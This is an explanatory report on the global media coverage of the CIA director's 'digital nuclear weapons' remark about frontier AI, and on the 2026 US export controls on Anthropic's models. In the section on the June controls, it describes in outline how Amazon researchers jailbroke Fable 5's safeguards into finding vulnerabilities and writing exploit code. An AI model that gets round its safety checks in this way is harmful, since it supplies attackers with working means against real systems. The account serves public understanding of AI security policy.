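# How the world's media received the CIA director's comparison of frontier AI to "digital nuclear weapons", June–August 2026

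## What Ratcliffe said, and the controls on AI models at the time

On June 30, 2026, John Ratcliffe, the director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that one could fairly call the capabilities of the most advanced artificial intelligence models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was speaking in Washington at a technology conference hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. News outlets in the United States, Latin America, Europe, Russia and Vietnam repeated the phrase over the following weeks. Several linked it to a dispute between the Trump administration and the AI company Anthropic over who could use Anthropic's newest models. The administration withdrew its restrictions on those models the day Ratcliffe spoke.

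The CIA collects and analyses intelligence and carries out covert action abroad. According to the CIA, its director manages that work along with counterintelligence and relations with foreign services, and reports to the Director of National Intelligence. Ratcliffe is the first person to have held both jobs. He was a congressman from Texas for more than five years, then Director of National Intelligence from May 2020 to January 2021, and he took over the CIA on January 23, 2025. The Commerce Department, not the CIA director, has a say over which customers an American software company may serve, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the orders in this story.

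### Frontier models and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, analyse a contract or work through a problem in biology. A model that is very good at programming is also good at finding mistakes in other people's programs and writing code that exploits them, which is the ability that worried US officials in 2026.

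Anthropic released two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. In its launch announcement, it described them as the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 was for general use. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, checked users' requests to it. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those that touched on hacking, most of biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival product. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic runs with the US government.

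An export control is a legal restriction on giving foreign countries or persons access to a technology. A company that wants to send a controlled item abroad must first get a licence, in this case from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export"), so a control can stop a company from letting some of its own engineers use its product.

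Commerce normally uses general regulations to identify the goods, software and technologies it controls. It can also write to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item because of where that item might end up. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, explains that Lutnick used one against Anthropic.

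### From June 12 to July 1

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

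The formal ground for the order was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. According to a Reuters report, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later traced the order to a more specific cause, a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). With the right prompting, they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

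Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials held that the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*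 (2026) reported a further worry that one of the partners with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider, was too close to China.

Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the government. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk, after a disagreement over the limits it wanted on military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting that designation in court. Bloomberg's report on Ratcliffe's speech, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2026), mentioned the dispute.

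The June 12 letter was legally new in several respects. Mayer Brown noted that if the controlled item was the model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers set by training), Commerce had never controlled one before. Customers also use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that remote use of software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some basis in the public record, but it found no precedent for turning that fear into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

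Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads the bureau, told a House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to have the order set aside.

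White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote early on that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the fault and Fable 5 would return to general release, and that it wanted "all of this to happen as soon as possible" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

The same concern led the government to make a milder request of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with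 a small group of partners at the government's request, had told the government who they were, and did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The request was not backed by a licence requirement. Accounts of export controls on "American AI models" in June 2026 usually conflate this request with the legal order to Anthropic.

Also on June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list and the scope of the requirement. Axios noted that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Four days later, Anthropic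 explained that it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often.

The controls ended on Tuesday, June 30, after eighteen days. Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" for both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic confirmed it the same day. In return, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a Reuters report on Lutnick's letter relayed by the German broadcaster DW. In a longer public list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards before broad release, to warn quickly of serious jailbreaks, and to supply computing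 power for government research. Fable 5 came back on Wednesday, July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

Some limits remained after the controls ended. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected partners, as Anthropic had always intended, and the company was still working with the government to extend access to partners beyond the US organisations cleared on June 26. GPT-5.6 stayed in limited preview until July, when the administration dropped its restrictions after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported. On the day of the speech, the government was easing its restrictions on these models but had not yet removed them all. Not all coverage reflected this change.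 Argentina's National Defence University reprinted an English-language article on the speech under the title *Dos activos estratégicos que requieren control* ("Two strategic assets that require control"), and the page still includes the statement that Fable 5 "remains restricted".

### The speech

The CIA published Ratcliffe's remarks on July 16, sixteen days after he gave them. The text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), is labeled "as prepared for delivery" and runs to about 2,000 words. It opens with the memorial wall at CIA headquarters, then covers recent operations: the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the rescue of an American airman shot down over Iran. Ratcliffe credits technology with part of that success and says future success will depend on it more. He says that when he became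 director, he put emerging technologies "right up there with China" as the agency's top priority.

Ratcliffe then deals mostly with how the CIA buys and organises technology. Acquiring a new system used to take up to 24 months, and the security assessment took at least nine more, by which time the product was out of date. The CIA now aims to finish most purchases within six months under a framework it announced in February (CIA, 2026), and Ratcliffe reports nearly 400 acquisitions in half a year. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. The Directorate of Digital Innovation has become the Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and has given up its offensive cyber work. The Center for Cyber Intelligence, now a full mission centre, is to be the "sword" to that directorate's "shield".

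This message was for suppliers, and the summit was a good place to deliver it. AWS, which has long sold cloud computing to the CIA, announced there up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies that move more of their work onto its systems. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* covers the credits and reports the reorganisation in detail, but it omits the nuclear comparison, which a specialist in government technology evidently did not consider the main news in the speech.

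The comparison is a single forty-word sentence about three-quarters of the way through, after he discusses the reorganisation, in a short passage on the CIA's own use of AI. Ratcliffe says that the effects of frontier models had come up in his conversations with many of the president's national-security and economic advisers, and that it "would not be misplaced" to describe what such models can do as "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

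Each part of that sentence is hedged. With the double negative "not misplaced", Ratcliffe defends the description against an objection without quite putting it forward himself. "Akin to" leaves open how the two things are alike. He compares what the models can do to weapons, but does not call the models themselves weapons. He also presents the judgement as something that came up in conversation among senior officials. This makes it less his own but arguably weightier, since he is telling the audience how people around the president talk about the subject. He names none of them and gives no date for the talks.

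Ratcliffe does not explain the comparison either. He does not say what a frontier model could destroy, or whether he means the scale of the damage, the difficulty of defence, the race between states or the danger of spread. The word "digital" suggests cyberattack, which fits the worry about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but he does not make the connection. His one extended example of AI in war comes much earlier and is about cheap drones rather than frontier models. He holds the drones largely responsible for the short life expectancy of Russian recruits at the front in Ukraine.

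In context, Ratcliffe's comparison is a reason for the CIA to hurry rather than to be cautious. If rivals are about to have something that powerful, the agency had better master it first. He says he cannot predict how fast AI will advance, but the CIA will do everything it can to get the best tools to its officers. It will "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct". He says there is no risk-free approach to emerging technology and the CIA cannot wait for one: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." Near the end, he adds that good intelligence will still depend on human judgement.

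### The prepared text and the words in the room

The first reports quoted Ratcliffe as he spoke, and he departed slightly from his prepared text. *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach*, from the cybersecurity news site The Record, confirms that he delivered the core of the comparison word for word.

| Prepared text | As quoted from the room | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|
| "the President's National Security and Economic advisors" | "the president's other national security and economic security advisors" | UNDEF |
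| "we talked about the impact" | "we're talking about the impact" | UNDEF |
| "it would not be misplaced" | "It would be… not misplaced" | UNDEF |
| "our competition with our adversaries" | "our competition with all of America's adversaries" | Insurance Journal |
| "the reality of conflict" | "the reality of conflict and asymmetric warfare" | FedScoop |
| "every algorithmic decision, every byte of data has implications" | "every algorithmic decision has implications" | The Record, FedScoop |
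| "only people can decide which path to follow" | "only people can decide which is the right way to go" | Insurance Journal |

(UNDEF is the Argentine defence university.)

Most of these are ordinary slips and flourishes of someone reading aloud. The changes around the comparison matter a little more. With "other", Ratcliffe counts himself among the president's advisers, and with "we're talking", he describes a continuing conversation instead of a past one. In the prepared text, the officials talked about the models' impact "and that" the description would not be misplaced, so the verdict is grammatically part of what they discussed. In the version from the room, the verdict is a separate sentence and sounds more like Ratcliffe's personal opinion. This difference is weak evidence, though, because the longer quotation comes from a reprint of another site's article, and the writer may have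 added the sentence break and the dots after "be".

A reporter's editing could change Ratcliffe's meaning more than any of his ad-libs did. Bloomberg reported that he had described AI's capabilities as "digital nuclear weapons" that are "rewriting the reality of conflict". Both phrases are his, but they are about 900 words apart in the prepared text, and the second describes advances in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. Combining them suggests he said that digital weapons comparable to nuclear ones are already changing war, which is a much stronger claim than he made.

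### What the speech leaves out

In his prepared text, Ratcliffe does not mention Anthropic, OpenAI, Mythos 5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Nor does he mention export controls on AI models, licences, or any proposed rule about who may release or use a model. The companies he names are SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell, as partners whose leaders he has invited to the CIA. Amazon was his host and its researchers had set off the June 12 order, but he does not mention their report. He discusses red tape only within the CIA, and is pleased to be cutting it there.

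One passage of the speech comes close to the subject of export controls. Ratcliffe says that adversaries "work to steal and manipulate America's advancements for their own ends" and that the president and his team are determined to prevent it. A listener who had followed the news from Anthropic could reasonably think of export controls as one possible response, but Ratcliffe goes on to describe the CIA as a safeguard against such threats and then turns to purchasing. This passage and the speech's timing are the main support for the view that he was defending the administration's controls. *Advanced AI is likened to digital nuclear weapons*, Thanh Hà's article in the Vietnamese newspaper Lao Động, presented that view as fact.

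## Coverage in the United States

American news organisations mostly treated the speech as a story about how the CIA buys and uses technology. Martin Matishak of The Record led with "major shifts" in the agency's approach to technology. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, ran *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), with Ratcliffe's refusal to wait for a risk-free approach directly under the headline. Government Executive reprinted that story on July 6. The Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026) opens with the CIA's reputation for being slow to change. None of these three headlines mentions nuclear weapons, whereas the French agency AFP focused its headline on them, as in Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026).

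Bloomberg's report, as reprinted in the Insurance Journal, also begins with Ratcliffe's plans for AI and quantum computing, and mentions the comparison in its second paragraph. FedScoop left the comparison out, as did at least one outlet that relied on its report. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) is a short summary of FedScoop's article. The trade site Executive Gov drew on Federal News Network instead. Its article, *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* (Bennet, 2026), covers only new offices and purchasing times, apart from a promotion for an intelligence-technology conference in the middle.

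| Outlet | Where the comparison appears | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | Second paragraph | CIA adoption of AI, and the Pentagon's arguments over military AI |
| The Record | Third paragraph | Reorganisation and purchasing |
| Nextgov (DiMolfetta) | Not in the headline or the line below it | Taking risks to adopt AI |
| Washington Examiner | Not in the headline or first two paragraphs | Faster adoption of AI |
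| FedScoop | Nowhere | Reorganisation and purchasing |
| SC Media | Nowhere | The same, in brief |
| Executive Gov (Bennet) | Nowhere | Purchasing reform |

This emphasis is roughly fair to the speech, which gives the comparison one sentence and the CIA's reorganisation several pages. It also suited the readers of several of these outlets, who work in government technology or sell to the government and for whom a new office for corporate partners is useful news. The CIA's purchasing was already in the news because the agency had announced its new acquisition framework in February. Matishak presented the speech as a progress report on Ratcliffe's promise, at his confirmation in early 2025, to make the agency less averse to risk. Amazon, as host, described a "tech renaissance" at the CIA, where analysts already use language models for repetitive tasks and quick translation.

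Some of these accounts made the purchasing reforms sound more complete than Ratcliffe did. In the prepared text, he says the CIA is "moving towards our goal" of finishing most acquisitions within six months. Amazon reported that the agency had already cut the time to under six months. The Record reported a drop from nearly three years to roughly six months, but the three years included the security assessment that followed the purchase, while the six months is a target for the purchase alone. Bloomberg correctly called the six months a goal, but wrote that Ratcliffe "promised to make organizational changes" when he was mostly describing changes he had already made.

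Bloomberg, The Record and FedScoop quoted no outside experts on the speech. Ratcliffe had not explained what he meant by "digital nuclear weapons", and none of the three outlets explained the phrase or reported asking the CIA about it.

### What The Record and Bloomberg did with the phrase

Matishak's version is the more careful of the two. He kept the reference to frontier models and the words "misplaced" and "akin to", preserving most of Ratcliffe's hedging. He introduced the phrase with his own gloss, writing that Ratcliffe had emphasised "the potential, and risk" of such models. In the prepared text, Ratcliffe uses the word "risk" only for the chances he wants the CIA to take. The gloss is still reasonable, since comparing something to a nuclear weapon implies that it is dangerous. Matishak also put the call to move fast just before the comparison, so a reader of The Record would have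 understood that Ratcliffe was arguing for speed.

Bloomberg reported that Ratcliffe had called for speed because rival countries were also working on AI, "likening its capabilities to 'digital nuclear weapons' that are 'rewriting the reality of ..." Most of this is accurate. "Likening" is a fair equivalent of "akin to". The link to rivals is also fair, because the sentence just before the comparison in the speech is about AI raising the stakes in competition with adversaries. Bloomberg quoted that sentence separately in its next paragraph.

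Bloomberg used the words "that are" to join two remarks that Ratcliffe made far apart and about different things. This misleadingly has him saying that frontier models are already acting as weapons on a nuclear scale. He supported the remark about conflict with the example of robots and drones, which is evidence that new technology is changing war, but not that frontier models are already such weapons.

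Bloomberg also widened the subject. Ratcliffe's comparison was about "these frontier AI models", but "its capabilities" in Bloomberg's sentence refers to AI in general, which includes software that is not a frontier model, such as a drone's guidance software. This makes the join harder to notice, because AI in the broad sense is in use on battlefields, and a reader who knows that has no reason to question the sentence.

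FedScoop's report suggests that Ratcliffe did not put the two phrases together himself when he spoke. Its writer, Billy Mitchell, heard the remark about "the reality of conflict and asymmetric warfare" and applied it to emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing, much as in the prepared text. Someone at Bloomberg most likely joined the phrases to save space. The quotation marks show two separate quotations, but a reader cannot tell from them how far apart the phrases were or that they had different subjects.

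### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Bloomberg explained more of the politics around the speech than the other outlets did. Four of the eleven paragraphs in its article deal with the Pentagon, Anthropic and President Trump's policy on military AI.

Anthropic's supply-chain designation, a label aimed at Pentagon contractors, resulted from a dispute over contract terms. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic declined, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon's terms would have made the law the only limit on military use of the models, whereas Anthropic wanted to restrict some lawful uses as well.

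By late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and use the company's new models, including Mythos, Axios (2026) reported. Trump later issued a memo telling defence and national-security agencies to adopt AI models quickly from a variety of suppliers and to seek assurances that nobody would interrupt their access, according to Bloomberg's summary. The memo addressed part of the dispute with Anthropic, because an agency with several suppliers depends less on any one company's conditions. It did not settle how much human involvement the use of AI would require.

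That question was becoming more pressing because the US military was using AI in its operations against Iran, and Bloomberg had reported earlier in June that the Pentagon was opening the way for wider use of AI in choosing targets. Under existing practice a human takes the first step, but the Pentagon's revised principles envisage AI starting an action while a human monitors it. Monitoring is a different job, because the human has to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

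Bloomberg placed Ratcliffe's assurance that only people can decide which way to go after a paragraph on targeting, where it reads like an answer to the worry about machines choosing whom to attack. In the speech, the line comes directly after a remark that good intelligence requires good judgement. Ratcliffe was talking about the work of CIA officers and did not discuss the Pentagon's targeting rules. The targeting paragraph is useful context that Bloomberg added.

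More surprisingly, Bloomberg's report does not mention the export controls on Anthropic's models, which the administration withdrew on the day of the speech. The Record and FedScoop do not mention them either. The withdrawal may have come too late for their deadlines, but the controls had been in the news since June 12. These three newsrooms specialise in business, cybersecurity and government technology, so their reporters were well placed to see a connection if Ratcliffe had drawn one. He may still have had the controls in mind, but the idea that the speech was a defence of them did not come from these reports.

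### "AI-powered" nuclear weapons

SHTF Plan, a fringe site that mixes disaster warnings with advice to buy gold, changed the meaning of the comparison with little editing. Its July 1 headline was "CIA Issues AI-Powered Nuclear Weapons Warning". Slavo (2026) wrote in the article's first sentence that the CIA had warned that "artificial intelligence-powered digital nuclear weapons" could sharpen rivalries between countries already at war.

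Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of frontier models to nuclear weapons. Slavo's added adjective turns this comparison into a description of a nuclear weapon that runs on AI. The article's opening keeps the word "digital", but the headline drops it, so nothing in the headline shows that the weapons are a figure of speech. Slavo quotes Ratcliffe's actual words a paragraph later, but because he has left out the frontier models, "their" in "their capabilities" refers to "AI tools".

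The mistake is easy to make partly because people do worry about AI in nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) warns that nuclear-armed states are rapidly building AI into their nuclear operations, and describes a July meeting at the Vatican where Nobel laureates, AI company experts and nuclear specialists discussed the danger. A week after the speech, Anderson, Keating and Patja (2026) discussed how AI may affect nuclear command and control and the risk of escalation in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*. Someone can be very worried about AI in nuclear forces and still think Ratcliffe's comparison is a poor one, because even an unremarkable model could do great harm in a missile launch system.

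### American commentary

Direct American replies to the comparison are hard to find. Some may still have been made, since a senator could respond in a hearing, or a guest on a cable programme, without anyone writing a column about it. The American arguments closest to Ratcliffe's remark come from people who were responding to someone else.

The closest statement from Congress came before the speech, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. At an Intelligence Committee hearing, he said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos 5 broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems, "not in weeks, but in hours". Slavo presented Warner, alongside Ratcliffe, as a second official sounding the alarm. Warner's claim would lend the comparison some support if it were accurate, but The New York Times had reported on June 23 that his description "simplified" what happened.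 The agency had run controlled tests in which AI helped to find security flaws, and the aim was not actual hacking. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it and get past any other defences.

Commentators had also been arguing about AI and nuclear weapons for months, partly because of the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* (2026), a digest from a widely read technology newsletter, recommends an interview with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on the parallels and differences between AI and nuclear weapons. It presents the interview as relief from a week of "overheated rhetoric in every direction".

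The technology writer M.G. Siegler suggested in an undated post that it might be time to drop the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons altogether. He traced it largely to the industry and the press, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's talk of the Manhattan Project, magazines' comparisons of Altman to Oppenheimer, and the nuclear analogy Anthropic's Dario Amodei used to argue against selling advanced chips to China. Siegler objected that people can fit AI into almost any story, as the cure for a problem or as its cause, and that exaggerating it serves nobody's real interest. This criticism applies fairly well to Ratcliffe, who gave his audience a dramatic image and left them to decide what it meant. But it does not show that the comparison is wrong, since an overused analogy can still describe a real danger.

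The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published the day before the speech, raised a more practical objection. The think tank criticised the policies that tend to follow once officials see a model as a dangerous weapon: export controls, releases to approved users only, and heavy restrictions on what a model will do. It warned that these could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while leaving in place the weaknesses that make cyberattacks so damaging. Efforts to keep models out of the wrong hands might also divert money and attention from protecting networks. The argument is stronger against people who take the nuclear comparison as a reason to restrict access to the models than against Ratcliffe, who drew no such conclusion and spent part of his speech on the CIA's own cyber defences.

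Ratcliffe returned to the subject on December 5 in an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. According to the Greek news site Enikos' *CIA* (2026), which drew on an Associated Press report, he repeated the comparison and expanded on it. He said that nuclear weapons had given the United States a strategic advantage that shaped the balance of power for decades, and that whoever won today's technology race would lead the world tomorrow. He added that the United States was ahead of China in the most powerful models, but that China had narrowed the gap in some areas.

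On this account, the comparison is more about the advantage a country gains from having the technology first than about what the technology could destroy. That fits the urgency of the June speech, though he gave the explanation five months later and it may not be exactly what he had in mind then. Again, not every headline mentioned the comparison. PBS News carried an Associated Press story from the same interview, *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026), which led with Ukraine and Iran.

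## The AFP report and coverage in Latin America

Many outlets outside the United States took their account of the speech from Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency. AFP sells its articles, known as wire reports, to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which reprint, translate or rewrite them. Editors usually leave the text alone but may write a new headline and a new standfirst, the summary line under the headline. Many of the changes to AFP's story in Latin America were in the headline or standfirst.

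Unlike the American trade press, AFP led with the nuclear comparison and connected it to the controls on Anthropic's models. Digital Journal ran the English version under the headline "CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons". The story's opening sentence called the comparison "a tacit defense" of the administration's "recent hard line" on releasing the most powerful AI technology.

That sentence also appears, in English, on an Arabic-language aggregator page, TechOrbit's *مقارنة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالأسلحة النووية* ("Comparing artificial intelligence to nuclear weapons"). TechOrbit does not credit AFP, but the sentence matches the agency's headline, including the omission of "digital". In the page's Arabic summary, Ratcliffe made the comparison to defend the administration's strict policy. The summary omits "tacit" and so presents an inference about what he left unsaid as his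 purpose. It also adds a "strategic warning" about AI spreading without oversight, which Ratcliffe did not give. Thanh Hà's article for Lao Động omits "tacit" in the same way.

### Was Ratcliffe defending the controls?

A tacit defense is unstated by definition, so Ratcliffe's silence about export controls neither refutes nor supports AFP's inference. The inference has to rest on his other remarks and on the circumstances.

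The best support is Ratcliffe's statement, in the prepared text, that the comparison came from talks with the president's "National Security and Economic advisors". The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic had a national-security justification, so both groups of advisors had reason to be discussing these models in June. Much earlier in the speech, he complains that adversaries steal American technology, and AFP quoted the complaint. Whether or not he meant it to, the comparison also makes limits on who can use the models easier to accept for listeners who agree with it, because no government lets a company sell nuclear weapons to any customer it likes.

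Ratcliffe used the comparison to press the CIA to adopt AI faster. AFP's Spanish and Portuguese versions report the comparison and mention that Washington had been restricting AI, but they leave out his push for the CIA to adopt it faster.

The timing also fits poorly with AFP's reading, because Lutnick withdrew the controls on the day of the speech. A comparison with nuclear weapons supports the June 12 order but is a poor argument for giving the public Fable 5 again. Ratcliffe may not have known that the withdrawal was imminent, since the decision belonged to Commerce. If he did know, the comparison was a strange choice for someone trying to help the administration.

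AFP therefore had good grounds for thinking that the remark supported the hard line, but much weaker grounds for suggesting that Ratcliffe intended it to. "Defense" can mean either, but most readers will probably take it to mean that he intended it, because people usually defend a policy deliberately.

### The Spanish and Portuguese texts

AFP made a weaker claim in its Spanish and Portuguese reports, which leave out the words "tacit defense". The Mexican business daily El Economista carried the full Spanish text, *Director de la CIA compara a la inteligencia artificial avanzada* (2026), and the Belo Horizonte newspaper Estado de Minas carried the Portuguese, *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026). Both versions say only that Ratcliffe spoke at a time when the Trump government had abruptly changed its AI policy for national security reasons. This wording is safer because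 it is true regardless of what he intended.

It can still lead readers to the same conclusion. Four of the nine paragraphs in El Economista's copy are about the change of policy, the order to Anthropic, its partial withdrawal and the limited release of GPT-5.6. None of this comes from the speech. AFP put it between the quotation about nuclear weapons and the rest of Ratcliffe's remarks, which makes the policy look like what he was talking about. The background is useful, though, and some of it would have left readers of the American trade press better informed.

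It is not clear why the English version went further. Estado de Minas and the Peruvian business daily Gestión published the story at 4:47 pm Washington time, about two hours before Digital Journal posted the English text. AFP may have added the inference in a later draft, or its Spanish-language editors may have left it out. The Estado de Minas copy ends with eight sets of initials, of the kind news agencies use to record who wrote, edited and translated a story, so many people could have made the change.

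AFP's account of the controls is mostly right but compressed. It reported that Washington had obliged Anthropic to bar access to its two most powerful models. The order covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by shutting everyone out. AFP used the term "export control" only for Anthropic and described OpenAI's limited release separately. In the Dominican Republic, an editor's summary attached to Diario Libre's *Jefe de la CIA define los modelos más avanzados de IA* (2026) blurred the two cases. It said the US government had imposed restrictions on companies "such as Anthropic and OpenAI", although the government had only made a request of OpenAI.

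### "Volantazo"

The most vivid word in the Spanish text is *volantazo*, a sudden jerk of the steering wheel, which describes the Trump government's change in AI policy. The word was AFP's, but in Peru, Gestión's *Modelos más avanzados de IA son “armas nucleares digitales”* (2026) used the whole sentence as its standfirst, which makes it look like the newspaper's own verdict on Washington. El Economista also printed the word, further down in its article. The Portuguese version uses *guinada*, a sharp turn, which is more common in political reporting.

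The description is fair for June 12. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts that Trump began his term in January 2025 with an executive order telling officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race, chiefly with China, and promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The order to Anthropic came less than a year after the plan.

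By June 30 the administration was already loosening its control over AI models, as AFP reported in the case of Mythos 5. Editors who wrote their own summaries missed this. On the day the last of the June 12 controls ended, El Economista wrote in its standfirst that the United States was tightening its control.

### What translation did to the quotation

Ratcliffe said that the description "would not be misplaced". In AFP's Spanish, comparing the models' capabilities with those of digital nuclear weapons "no sería descabellado", and in Portuguese it "não seria disparatado". Both adjectives mean something close to "crazy" or "absurd". Readers who reached the quotation in Spanish or Portuguese therefore saw a weaker claim than the one Ratcliffe made, because a comparison can be wrong without being crazy, whereas one that is not misplaced is presumably reasonable.

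Both translations also include the phrase "as we have already mentioned", which is missing from AFP's English quotation, "It would be...not misplaced". The dots could mark a pause, but AFP probably cut these words, in which Ratcliffe referred back to his talks with the president's advisers. If so, he was still reporting a view that had come up among officials, as in the prepared text, and the cut makes the judgement sound more personal than it was. A translator could instead have misheard him or smoothed over a stumble.

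Other changes are smaller. Ratcliffe had boasted of inviting Elon Musk and other company leaders to the CIA. In AFP's Spanish version he "reconoció" (acknowledged) having met them, and in the Portuguese he "admitiu" (admitted) it, which makes the boast read like a concession. El Economista's copy misspells Fable 5 as "Fiable 5", which means "Reliable 5".

In the Portuguese text, Fable 5 "segue fora de linha", a literal translation of the Spanish *fuera de línea* ("offline"). Brazilians generally use *fora de linha* for a discontinued product, so a reader in Belo Horizonte could have concluded that Anthropic had scrapped the model, which came back a day later. The slip also suggests that AFP translated the Portuguese version from the Spanish one, which would explain why the two share their paragraph order and the extra phrase in the quotation.

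### From "akin to" to "are"

The headlines moved in the opposite direction from the quotation, and most made Ratcliffe's comparison stronger. El Economista stayed closest to his words with *compara* ("compares"). Diario Libre and Estado de Minas, which both credit AFP, used *define como* ("defines as"). So did Diario Las Américas, a Spanish-language daily in Miami, in *Jefe de la CIA define los modelos más avanzados de IA*, and Jornal de Brasília, a second Brazilian newspaper, in *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026). Gestión made the strongest claim with *son* ("are").

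| Outlet | Headline in English translation | What became of "akin to" |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Journal (English original) | CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons | Kept as a comparison, but without "digital" |
| El Economista (Mexico) | CIA director compares advanced AI with "digital nuclear weapons" | Kept as a comparison |
| Diario Libre (Dominican Republic), Diario Las Américas (Miami) | CIA chief defines most advanced AI models as "digital nuclear weapons" | Replaced by a label |
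| Estado de Minas, Jornal de Brasília (Brazil) | The same, in Portuguese | Replaced by a label |
| Gestión (Peru) | Most advanced AI models are "digital nuclear weapons", CIA chief warns | Replaced by a statement of fact, attributed to Ratcliffe |

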